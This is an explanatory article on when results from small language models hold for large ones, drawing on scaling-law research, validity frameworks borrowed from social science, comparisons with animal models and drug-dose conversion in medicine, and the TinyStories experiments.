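# Which findings from small language models hold for large ones, and why model size matters

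## Small models as stand-ins for large ones

A language model is a neural network that predicts how text continues. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have hundreds of billions of them. Only a few companies can afford to train a model that large. Everyone else, and often those companies too, experiments on models hundreds or thousands of times smaller and hopes that the results hold for the large ones. Timothy Nguyen, a machine learning researcher at DeepMind, asked in Quanta Magazine's 2023 article *Tiny Language Models Come of Age*, "Where and why does size matter?" He thought there should be a science of that. So far there is mostly a collection of cases, and they do not all agree. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University drew a comparison with medicine, where mice may be good stand-ins for humans in studies of vision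 but doubtful ones in studies of depression.

Small models are attractive mainly because they take far less computing power to train. According to Quanta Magazine, training a model like GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT in 2023 and has nearly 200 billion parameters, takes at least 1,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic) for weeks. The largest of the TinyStories models, which two Microsoft researchers trained on synthetic children's stories, needed four GPUs for no more than a day.

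Small models are also cheap enough to train repeatedly. A training run starts from random parameter values and usually takes its data in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes both, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce slightly different models. With twenty runs, a researcher can estimate how much of an effect is luck, which is hardly possible with one. Leshem Choshen of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab said more generally in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* that "small models allow researchers to experiment with lower stakes." Having fewer parameters may also make a model easier to inspect, although ten million is still a lot to look through.

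There is no agreed cutoff for a "small" model. The small models that IBM, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have released go up to about 10 billion parameters. A workable convention for research is "tiny" for models under about 100 million parameters, "small" for models up to a few billion and "large" for models above that, though these limits shift over time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the largest reported sizes have stayed near 1 trillion parameters for three years, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of several of their biggest models, so the true maximum is hard to know.

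### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 2.30 for 10% and 4.61 for 1%. Researchers report the average over many tokens, and lower is better. After each batch of text, the training algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would. An untrained network produces gibberish, but after training on billions or trillions of tokens, it can continue text it has never seen.

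This average covers very different skills. The word after "going" is often "to", and predicting it takes only some grammar. Completing "the capital of France is" requires knowing a fact, and predicting the next word in a passage that contains "not" may take a little logic. Two models with the same loss can be good at different things, so a finding about loss may not apply to abilities.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual estimate. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, so 4 more. This gives

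compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The estimate omits some computation that depends on how much text the model processes at once, but this was a small share of the total in the models that Kaplan and colleagues studied.

Under the rule, training compute grows faster than model size, because larger models are normally trained on more tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion to make the best use of a compute budget. In practice, this means about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 10 million parameters would then train on 200 million tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^16 operations. A model with 100 billion parameters would train on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The larger model therefore needs a hundred million times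 as much compute for ten thousand times as many parameters.

### A formula for the loss

From the same training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that gives the final loss L of a model with N parameters after D tokens:

L = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

L0 is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss that a network would have even after perfect training, because it has only N parameters. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The exponents a and b set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. A formula of this kind, fitted to training runs, is called a scaling law.

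With unlimited data, B/D^b falls to zero and leaves a floor of L0 + A/N^a, which depends only on model size. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the constants because the published ones fitted the data badly; the original fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered the results of 240 runs from a published figure, using the colour of each dot to read its loss, and obtained L0 = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For a model with a billion parameters, N^a is about 1,350, so the size penalty A/N^a is 482.01/1,350 ≈ 0.36 and the floor is about 2.17.

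| Parameters | Size penalty, A/N^a | Loss floor with unlimited data | Probability of the correct token at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.77 | 3.59 | 2.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 2.17 | 11% |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.89 | 15% |

The last column converts the loss back into a probability (a geometric mean over tokens). If the formula is right, no amount of text of this kind will get a 10-million-parameter model of this design below a loss of 3.59. Each hundredfold increase in size divides the penalty by about five, so going from 10 million to a billion parameters lowers the floor by 1.41, and going from a billion to 100 billion lowers it by only 0.29.

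The top and bottom rows of the table are extrapolations, because the runs covered only models from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters. The original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues (L0 = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392) give floors of 3.41, 2.05 and 1.77, which are 0.12 to 0.18 lower. The two sets give different floors but almost the same drop from a billion to 100 billion parameters. Combining constants from different sets gives wrong results, because a higher A partly offsets a higher exponent. Either set gives a size penalty of 0.36 at a billion parameters, but the newer A with the older exponent would give 0.43.

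Kaplan and colleagues reported an even stranger exponent for size, 0.076. Their formula had no L0, and their parameter count left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The exponent depends heavily on how parameters are counted. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) added a fixed number to every model's parameter count, or subtracted it, and refitted the formula. With shifts of up to about 40 million parameters, the size exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. A fixed shift distorts the smallest models' counts most.

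Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the true exponents for size and data are both close to one third, for reasons that have little to do with the particular text or network, and that data and architecture mainly change A and B. They present this as a hypothesis and support it with fits to three families of models. If they are right, a small experiment could give the right exponents for almost any large model but the wrong loss, if the large model's data or design changed A or B.

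Curves that fit the same training runs well can still give very different predictions at much larger compute. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that fit the runs at least as well as those found by the standard method. They then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, where estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation in the standard method, but they also built an example in which two nearly perfect fits gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

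### Four senses of "carry over"

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, borrow terms for this problem from the social sciences. The small model researchers experiment on is the proxy, and the large model they want to learn about is the target. A cause-and-effect finding that is true of the proxy has external validity if it also holds in the target. No number of experiments on proxies can settle whether it does, so someone eventually has to train a larger model and check.

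What the larger model would have to show depends on the claim. A finding can carry over in at least four senses:

1. The effect has the same direction. The TinyStories researchers saw hints that networks with few, wide layers did better on factual questions than deep, narrow ones; this would carry over if wide large models also did better, by whatever margin.
2. The options have the same ranking. Of five candidate sets of training data, the one that gives the best small model also gives the best large one.
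3. The amount is the same, or a formula predicts it. The Chinese company DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from proxies that used a thousandth of the compute, as König and colleagues note.
4. The internal mechanism is the same. An attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from, copies a repeated name by the same steps in both models.

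Some kinds of findings can carry over from small models to large ones when others do not. Suppose two changes to a training recipe both help at every size, but one helps more in small models and the other more in large ones. A researcher who tested only small models would correctly conclude that both changes help large models, but would rank them in the wrong order. The best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) usually falls as models grow, so a small model's best value is usually too high for a large one, but the trend is often regular enough to extrapolate. Two models can also reach the same answers by different internal steps, which comparing their scores would not reveal.

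Numerical predictions also carry over more easily to a different model size than to a different training recipe. König and colleagues cite several studies in which scaling laws for model size and data held only while the mix of training text stayed the same.

### What else changes with size

A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in more than its parameter count, so the phrase "size matters" is easy to misread. The clearest example is DeepMind's comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula also gives Chinchilla a lower loss (1.97) than Gopher (2.00), because Gopher's lower size penalty does not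 make up for its higher data penalty.

A model's shape, however, has little effect on its loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. The formula can therefore represent size with a single number, N, though shape may still matter for particular abilities.

The breadth of the training data tends to change with size too. A tiny model may be trained only on children's stories and a large one on much of the web, so the tiny model may lack a skill only because its text didn't include it. A learning rate that suits one size can also handicap another, so an experiment that uses the same rate for every size will partly measure the effect of a poorly suited rate. Large models also often get further training in answering questions and following instructions. Comparing such a model with a small one trained only to predict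 text confuses the effect of size with the effect of the extra training.

A controlled experiment can hold most of this constant, but comparisons between published models usually cannot. Models of different sizes also often come from different years, and the size needed for a given score has fallen quickly. Scientific American reported that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had 540 billion parameters in 2022, and that by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could do it. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance generally halves about every 3.3 months. More recently, Stanford HAI found that OLMo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion parameters, had results comparable on several benchmarks to those of Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger. Stanford HAI credited careful pruning,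 deduplication and selection of the training data.

Some of this fall may come from training data that resembles the benchmark tasks. König and colleagues point to evidence that developers increasingly choose such data, which would raise scores at a given size without an equal gain in general ability. The fall also doesn't seem to extend to everything a model stores. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 100 openly available models with known release dates on obscure facts and found no statistically detectable improvement over time at a given size. The estimated trend was about a tenth of what the halving rate implies.

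## The comparison with animal models in medicine

Ellie Pavlick told Quanta Magazine that mice may be good stand-ins for human vision but doubtful ones for depression. She was drawing on a distinction that psychiatry has used for decades. In 1984 the psychologist Paul Willner proposed judging animal models of depression by three kinds of validity, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. A model has face validity if the animal's condition looks like the human one, construct validity if the condition comes about in the same way, and predictive validity if a treatment's effect on the animal predicts its effect on patients.

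Mouse vision has fairly poor face validity. Mice are nocturnal and rely heavily on smell, hearing and touch, as Perlman notes in *Mouse models of human disease* (2016). They also lack a fovea, the patch of retina that people use for reading. But much of the underlying biology is the same. Both species need an enzyme made from the RPE65 gene to renew the pigment that absorbs light, and both lose most of their sight without it. Giving animals a working copy of the gene restored some of their vision, and in 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a treatment that does the same for people.

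Animal models of depression have a problem with construct validity. Nobody knows exactly what causes depression in people, so nobody can check that a mouse has the same condition. In the forced swim test, a researcher puts a mouse or rat in a tank of water that it can't climb out of and times how long it floats without struggling. Floating looks a little like giving up, and antidepressants reduce it. But the animal may be saving energy, and the drugs reduce floating within about a day, while they usually take weeks to help patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), psychiatric researchers often settle for traits they can measure in several species, such as a weak working memory, even where the link to the disorder is uncertain.

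### How many treatments get from animals to patients

In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (2024), Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues collected 367 therapies from 122 systematic reviews. To allow time for development, they then looked at the 281 whose first animal experiment was more than ten years old.

| Field | Therapies | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved |
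|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory disease, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |

None of the 16 mental health therapies was approved, which fits Pavlick's remark but is weak evidence for it. Even if the true approval rate were 5%, as in the whole sample, there would be about a 44% chance that none of the 16 would be approved.

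A therapy can fail to reach approval because of side effects or because nobody paid for the next trial, so the 5% figure doesn't mean that 95% of animal findings were wrong. The sample is also unusual because it comes from reviews that set out to study translation from animals to people, and researchers may write more of those in fields that have already had some success. The figure also has no baseline. Ineichen and colleagues suggest comparing it with approval rates for medical devices, which are mostly developed without animal testing, and say those rates might be similarly modest.

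The same paper reports an 86% "concordance" between animal and human results. This is a ratio of success rates, not the share of animal results that held up. Pooled over 62 therapies, human studies were positive 0.86 times as often as animal studies of the same therapy. A useless treatment would score close to 1 if researchers published mostly positive results about it in both animals and humans. Ineichen and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their data. Melatonin for stroke did well in animals and in early trials but has not become standard care. Across the 62 therapies, 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials.

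Other success rates depend just as much on what is counted. *Animal to human translation*, a scoping review of such figures, describes one study of 101 articles that reported promising treatments in animals. Only 16 of the treatments had gone into clinical trials, and 12 of those had a positive result, so the success rate is 75% or 12%, depending on whether the denominator is 16 or 101. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* classified 83 drugs that had gone on to human trials after being tested on acute injuries in rodents. Three were new drugs approved for the injury in question, four more were approved with caveats, and another 29 were approved for a different condition. Counting those 29 raises the success rate from 8% to 43%.

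Some of the failures have little to do with species. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while stroke patients tend to be old and have several illnesses. In cardiac arrest studies, the animals got the drug after about 9.5 minutes and the patients after about 19.4. Many animal studies also lacked randomisation, or lacked blinding, so the people scoring the results knew which animals had been treated. Such a study could give misleading results even for other animals of the same species. The small-model equivalent is an experiment that changed the data or the learning rate along with the model's size.

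### One set of data and two opposite answers

The record is especially poor for inflammation. By 2013, nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients had failed. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) investigated whether the failures arose because mice respond differently from humans. They measured gene expression, which is how actively cells use each gene, in white blood cells from 167 trauma patients, 244 burn patients and four volunteers who had received a small dose of bacterial toxin. They made the same measurements in mice with corresponding injuries.

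In the patients, 4,918 genes with a known mouse counterpart changed at least twofold. The changes agreed closely between human burns and human trauma, with an R² of 0.91 (R² is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none). Between people and mice, R² was at most 0.09. Only 47% to 63% of the genes changed in the same direction in both species, and chance alone would give 50%. Gene activity also returned to normal much faster in the mice, within hours to four days, compared with one to six months or more in patients.

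Takao and Miyakawa reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2015). They kept only genes that had changed significantly in both species. Among these, 77% to 93% changed in the same direction, and the rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.68.

An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose that 100 genes change strongly in patients. In mice, 30 of these also change strongly, 25 of them in the same direction as in people. The other 70 barely respond in mice, so their small changes are mostly noise, and half of them (35) match the human direction by chance. Across all 100 genes, the direction agrees in 25 + 35 = 60% of cases, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Among the 30 that changed strongly in both species, it agrees in 25, or 83%.

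The choice of statistic widened the gap a little further. Seok and colleagues reported squared correlations, while Takao and Miyakawa reported unsquared ones. Squaring Takao and Miyakawa's 0.43 and 0.68 gives 0.18 and 0.46, which are still well above Seok and colleagues' 0.09, but closer to it than the published figures.

Seok and colleagues asked whether the genes that respond in people also respond in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa asked whether genes that respond in both species respond in the same way. The second result is hard to use for someone who has only mice, because choosing which genes to compare requires human data. Such a person would have to start from the genes that changed in mice. Seok and colleagues also tried this, and the correlations for the mouse data were still no higher than 0.22.

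A third analysis, *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* (Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues, 2016), grouped all the genes by pathway, meaning the chain of molecular events they take part in, instead of picking genes by a cutoff. It then compared which inflammatory pathways went up or down. The pathways overlapped significantly in 57% of comparisons between a human and a mouse dataset, 96% of those between two human datasets, and only 47% of those between two mouse datasets. The mouse experiments therefore resembled one another no more often than they resembled the human ones. Mice injected with *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria matched most of the human studies well, but mice given *Streptococcus pneumoniae* in the windpipe matched none of them. Asking whether mice are good models of inflammation is therefore too broad a question, and asking whether small language models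 are good proxies for large ones may be too broad in the same way.

The study by Seok and colleagues covered only white blood cells in a handful of acute conditions, so it also seems wrong to generalise far beyond its data. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations* took the result as a reason to expect no better correlation in any other field, but the genetic blindness described above is a counterexample.

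### Converting a dose

The right drug dose per kilogram also differs between mice and people, but this difference follows a rule. *Pyrimethamine reduced tumour growth in pre-clinical cancer models*, a systematic review, started from a mouse dose of 20 mg of pyrimethamine per kilogram. The same dose per kilogram would be 1,200 mg for a 60 kg adult. Converting by body surface area instead, as the review did, gives 96 mg.

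The conversion assumes 3 kg of body weight per square metre of body surface for a mouse and 37 kg for an adult, so a 20 g mouse has a surface of 0.0067 square metres and a 60 kg adult has 1.62 square metres. The adult weighs 3,000 times as much as the mouse but has only about 243 times the surface. The mouse's total dose is 0.4 mg, so the adult's is 243 times that, or 97 mg (the reviewers rounded intermediate values). Dividing the mouse's dose per kilogram by 37/3, or 12.3, gives the adult's dose per kilogram directly. Scaling by weight alone would therefore have given this patient about twelve times too much.

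Surface area works because small animals run faster. A 30 g mouse uses about seven times as much energy per gram of tissue as a 70 kg person, by Perlman's figures, and animals with a fast metabolism generally clear drugs faster too. The general formula is

human dose per kg = animal dose per kg × (animal weight / human weight)^(1 − b)

Setting b = 1 gives the naive conversion. Surface area corresponds to b = 0.67, because surface grows roughly as the two-thirds power of weight. The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) traces conversion by surface area to studies of cancer drugs from 1966 and 1970, in which the highest tolerable doses for animals and people were similar when researchers expressed them per square metre. In later analyses of the same drugs, b = 0.75 fitted better. In the pyrimethamine example, 0.75 would give 162 mg and 0.67 would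 give 85 mg. The fixed factors of 3 and 37 give 97 mg because they also allow for body shape. The FDA kept 0.67, partly because it gives a lower, safer dose.

Even then, the FDA doesn't rely on the formula alone. A company planning a first trial in healthy volunteers starts from the highest dose that caused no significant increase in harmful effects in animals, converts it to a human dose, and then normally divides by at least 10. If the starting figure were 20 mg/kg in mice, the first volunteer would get no more than about 10 mg in total. The margin allows for differences between species that the formula can't account for. For example, a severe headache might go undetected in an animal.

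The right scaling can also depend on where the drug acts. *Chronic Oral Administration of Mineral Oil Compared With Corn Oil* used the FDA's factor of 12.3 in reverse to convert a human dose of 4 ml of mineral oil a day into 15 microlitres for a mouse. Scaling by the surface area of the intestine instead gave 30 microlitres, and the researchers tried both doses.

Converting drug doses from animals to humans is probably the closest medical equivalent of a scaling law. The right dose changes with body size regularly enough for a formula to predict it, much as the best learning rate does when a language model grows. But researchers came to trust the formula only because people had already taken the cancer drugs, so researchers could compare doses across species.

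### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers can rely on a mouse experiment only if they know that mice and people are alike in the relevant respects. But if they have to study people closely enough to be sure of this, they no longer need the mouse. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks pressed this objection in *Brute Science* (1996). Daniel Steel named it the extrapolator's circle and tried to answer it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

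Steel answers that partial knowledge of the target species can be enough. A researcher first works out, step by step, how a cause leads to its effect in the animal, and then compares the two species only at the steps where they are likely to differ. If every route to the effect runs through one late step, comparing that step alone may be enough, because any earlier difference that matters would show up there.

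His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, so toxicologists have to decide which animal is the better guide to humans. In both animals the liver turns aflatoxin into a reactive chemical that damages DNA, but mice neutralise this chemical much more efficiently than rats do. Researchers can test human liver tissue for the same ability without exposing anyone to aflatoxin, and they have found that humans are closer to rats in this respect. They needed to know something about people to do this, but not whether aflatoxin gives people cancer, so the argument isn't circular.

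This reply seems right, but it depends on knowing the mechanism and guessing where the species might differ. Depression has no agreed mechanism to compare. Animal studies of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, correctly showed that it worked but missed a severe side effect because, as Ineichen and colleagues point out, the virus responsible doesn't occur in rodents. Comparing the steps by which the drug acts on the disease would not have revealed that side effect. Steel's method is also better at showing that an effect exists than at estimating its size.

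König and colleagues describe a similar problem in machine learning. They define the effect of a change, such as adding maths text to the training data, as the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, for one particular training recipe. Model size is part of the recipe, so in principle every size has its own effect, and an experiment on a small model measures only one of them. On this view, a claim that a scaling law exists is usually a claim about external validity, so checking it also requires a larger model.

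Their framework separates this problem from three others that can spoil an experiment. The examples in the table are mostly illustrations.

| Validity | Question | A mouse experiment that fails | A small-model experiment that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given limited data? | Too few mice to tell an effect from luck | One run per option, so a lucky seed picks the winner |
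| Internal | Did the change really cause the difference? | The scorer knows which mice got the drug | The run with new data also had a new learning rate |
| External | Does the effect also occur in the target? | The drug helps young mice but not old patients | Maths text helps a 1-billion-parameter model but not a 90-billion one |
| Construct | Do the treatment and the measurement match the question? | Time spent floating doesn't measure depression | A cheaper kind of training replaces the one in question |

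Experiments on small models tend to do well on statistical and internal validity, since researchers can afford many controlled runs. Their weak point is external validity. Working directly on the large model removes that problem but can introduce another. To find out how much private text a model would leak, for instance, researchers often take a finished model and train it further on that text several times over. In its original training it would typically have seen the text once, early on, and largely forgotten it. According to König and colleagues, the shortcut therefore tends to exaggerate the leak. ("Construct validity" means something slightly different here than it does for Willner, who asked whether the animal's condition has the same origin as the patient's.)

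### Where language models differ from mice

The most important difference is that researchers can train the same kind of language model at many sizes. To learn about a model with 100 billion parameters, they can train models with 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion, keep the architecture, prediction task and sources of text the same, and see whether the effect grows, shrinks or reverses as the models get larger. Medicine has mice, rats, dogs and monkeys, but these species differ in diet, diseases and lifespan as well as size, and tests in different species can give different safe doses. When they do, the FDA normally goes by the most sensitive species unless there is evidence that another is more relevant to people.

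The circle is easier to escape with language models because researchers can test predictions from smaller models at each larger size. Cost, rather than research ethics, limits tests on the largest models. Researchers still can't test predictions about models larger than any yet trained, and an ability that appears only in those models would give them nothing to measure in smaller ones. But a trend that has held over a thousandfold increase in size is better evidence for extrapolation than a single result in mice.

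Extrapolation is harder for language models in another respect, because Steel's method requires a target to examine. In medicine the targets are people, who can give blood and liver samples before anyone tries the drug on them. A company predicting how its next model will behave can't examine that model, because it hasn't trained it yet. Once the model exists, it is easier to examine than a person, since the company can inspect every parameter and repeat a test as often as it likes.

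Animals also share common descent, which separately trained networks lack. Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) explain in *Model Organisms* that shared evolutionary history justifies treating one species as a sample of a larger group, although each claim still needs its own evidence. In a tiny worm, biologists found key genes for programmed cell death, the process by which a body disposes of its own cells, and then found corresponding genes in people. Perlman argues that mice are most reliable for studying processes that evolved before the ancestors of rodents and primates separated some 85 million years ago. The basic system for making antibodies is much older and works similarly in mice and people. They maintain long-lived immune cells differently, presumably because people live so much longer. This guidance is useful, but Perlman admits that nobody can yet predict which mouse studies will help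 people.

A small and a large language model usually have no common ancestor. Each started from its own random numbers, unless a developer made the small one by cutting down the large one or training it to imitate the large one's output. They share an architecture and a training process that pushes them in the same direction, so their similarities are closer to convergent evolution than to common descent. Convergent evolution gave octopuses and people similar camera-like eyes with differently arranged retinas, and similar output from two models is likewise only weak evidence of a similar mechanism. Two transformers trained on the same text do, however, have far more in common to begin with than an octopus and a person.

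For people who like the comparison with biology, it is enough that the same kinds of mistakes occur in both fields, even if the two cases don't match in every detail. Pavlick also compared studying small language models to sequencing the fruit fly genome before the human one, partly as practice on a simpler case. König and colleagues borrowed their four kinds of validity from the social sciences, which face the same question about people. AI safety researchers use the biological term "model organism" for models that they deliberately give a bad behaviour.

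The 5% approval rate in medicine can't be used to estimate the odds that a small-model result will hold in large models, because those odds depend on the result. The name "model organism" can also mislead by suggesting a basis for generalising that doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Hardalupas (2021) that artificial neural networks are more like Krogh organisms. Biologists choose these animals because one unusual feature makes a problem easy to study, and usually don't generalise from them. The standard example is the squid, whose main nerve fibre is thick enough to insert an electrode into.

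Hardalupas was writing about networks as stand-ins for animals and people. The objection is weaker when a small language model stands in for a large one, because the target is at least clear. But it does apply to some tiny models, which researchers choose because a mechanism is easy to see in them. Findings from these models can still be useful. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve impulses travel by studying squid, and physiologists who recorded from other animals' nerves found that the basic account held for them too.

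## TinyStories: fluent English from very small models

Before 2023, language models with around 100 million parameters wrote poor English. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), with 125 million parameters, rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words. English might have been too complicated for a network of that size, or the web might have covered so many subjects that a small network had little room left for learning to write. To find out, Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, trained even smaller models on text with ordinary grammar and simple plots but few subjects and a small vocabulary.

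### Two million synthetic stories

Ronen Eldan, a mathematician at Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine that he had the idea for TinyStories after reading a story to his five-year-old daughter. Children's stories are short and use few words, but the writer still has to follow the rules of grammar, know some facts about the world and remember who did what. Eldan needed a couple of million stories, too many to write by hand, so he generated them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

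The first stories were too similar. When Eldan asked GPT-4 for stories for four-year-olds, about a fifth were about children who go to the park and are scared of the slides. He therefore had GPT-4 list about 1,500 nouns, verbs and adjectives that a small child might know. For each story, a program randomly chose a noun, a verb and an adjective to include, along with features such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. Given the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", for example, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl whose newly decorated room collapses in a storm. If the list had 500 words of each type, they would form 125 million combinations, and only about one story in sixty would share its three words with another.

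Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models on roughly two million of these stories. Most of the models had between 1 million and 33 million parameters. To grade the models, they wrote the beginnings of about 50 new stories, often stopping mid-sentence, and had each model complete every beginning ten times. GPT-4 then marked the endings out of 10, as if a student had written them, for grammar, creativity and consistency with the beginning.

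| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64 | 1 million | 6.14 | 4.68 | 4.45 |
| TinyStories, width 128 | 2.5 million | 7.23 | 5.97 | 7.10 |
| TinyStories, width 256 | 8.3 million | 7.72 | 6.54 | 8.02 |
| TinyStories, width 512 | 28 million | 8.34 | 6.85 | 8.95 |
| GPT-2 small | 125 million | 5.40 | 3.70 | 4.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
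| GPT-4 | not published | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

The four TinyStories models in the table have eight layers each. The one with 28 million parameters came close to GPT-4 in grammar but was well behind it in creativity. In one test story, a mean-looking man tells a girl called Katie that he wants to take her cat. The 1-million-parameter model kept repeating that Katie wanted to be friends. The 28-million-parameter model wrote a sad but coherent ending in which the man runs off with the cat and Katie never sees it again.

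A model could also get good marks by copying its training data. To check, Eldan and Li cut off 100 training stories at roughly 40% of their length and had the models finish them. The new endings had little in common with the originals, and most of their four- and five-token sequences appeared nowhere in the training data. Eldan and Li acknowledge they can't rule out subtler copying, in which a model reuses a plot but changes all the details.

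### Why the comparison with GPT-2 is misleading

The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, also did badly on the same tests. In its version of the cat story, the man threatens to take Katie to court, then to jail, the hospital, the morgue and the crematorium. Its continuation of a story about a sad talking pumpkin turned into something like a sports interview.

The TinyStories models had an advantage in this test because they had seen almost nothing but stories like the ones in it, while GPT-2 learned from web pages, where sports interviews are more common than talking pumpkins. The result therefore doesn't show that 28 million parameters are better than 1.5 billion. Timothy Nguyen compared the TinyStories models to a toddler who practises only toddler tasks and so might do better at them than an adult. When asked what language people speak in France, GPT-2 answered correctly, but the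 28-million-parameter model answered "English".

The grading may have favoured the TinyStories models too. GPT-4 had helped write their training data, so it may have given higher marks to writing in their style. Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence told Quanta Magazine that he would have liked to see its marks compared with those of human graders. He didn't think any such bias would affect comparisons between TinyStories models, which were the main purpose of the experiment.

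What the comparison does show is that coherent English doesn't require hundreds of millions of parameters if the subject matter is narrow enough.

### Grammar first, consistency later

During training, the grammar score levelled off earlier than the scores for consistency and creativity. Models also needed fewer parameters to learn grammar. Going from 1 million to 2.5 million parameters raised the consistency score by 2.65 points but the grammar score by only 1.09.

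Eldan's explanation is that the training loss counts every word equally. A model gains as much from predicting "I want to have" as from predicting "ice cream", whereas a child only cares about getting the ice cream.

Later studies found a similar order in much larger models, though they used different tests. Several used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *CxMP* (2026) tested copies of two OLMo-2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. After about 50 billion tokens, the models got roughly 80% of BLiMP right, and improved by only a point or two afterward. They took longer to learn what particular sentence patterns imply.

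*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that models also learned where phrases like "not to mention" can go in a sentence before they learned what they mean. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that models learned the structure of words well before their internal representations of meaning settled.

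The claim that small models can master grammar also holds fairly well in Chinese. In *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024), a model with 410 million parameters reached about 80% accuracy after training on one billion tokens, and more parameters or data helped little. But even models with billions of parameters scored 20 to 30 points below people on some kinds of sentence, such as those that leave out words the reader has to supply.

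None of these studies tested whether a model keeps a story consistent, but they support the broader claim that models learn the form of language before its meaning. They support a shared order of learning, not equal scores or training times.

### Width, depth and keeping track of a story

Eldan and Li found hints that wide, shallow networks are better at facts and deep ones are better at following a story. The evidence came from short prompts that tested either facts (can cows fly?) or memory for context (which pocket is the candy in?). A model with a single, very wide layer got some facts right but failed every context prompt, while a model with eight narrow layers got no facts right but sometimes kept track of the context.

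Eldan and Li called these findings "only suggestive", and the evidence is thin, consisting of nine factual prompts and six context prompts. The one-layer model may also have completed more factual prompts correctly just because it was larger, with 21 million parameters compared with the narrow model's 1 million.

The table of scores in TinyStories allows a fairer comparison of width and depth for grammar and consistency, though not for facts. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² parameters, so doubling the width and dividing the number of layers by four leaves the total number of parameters in the layers unchanged.

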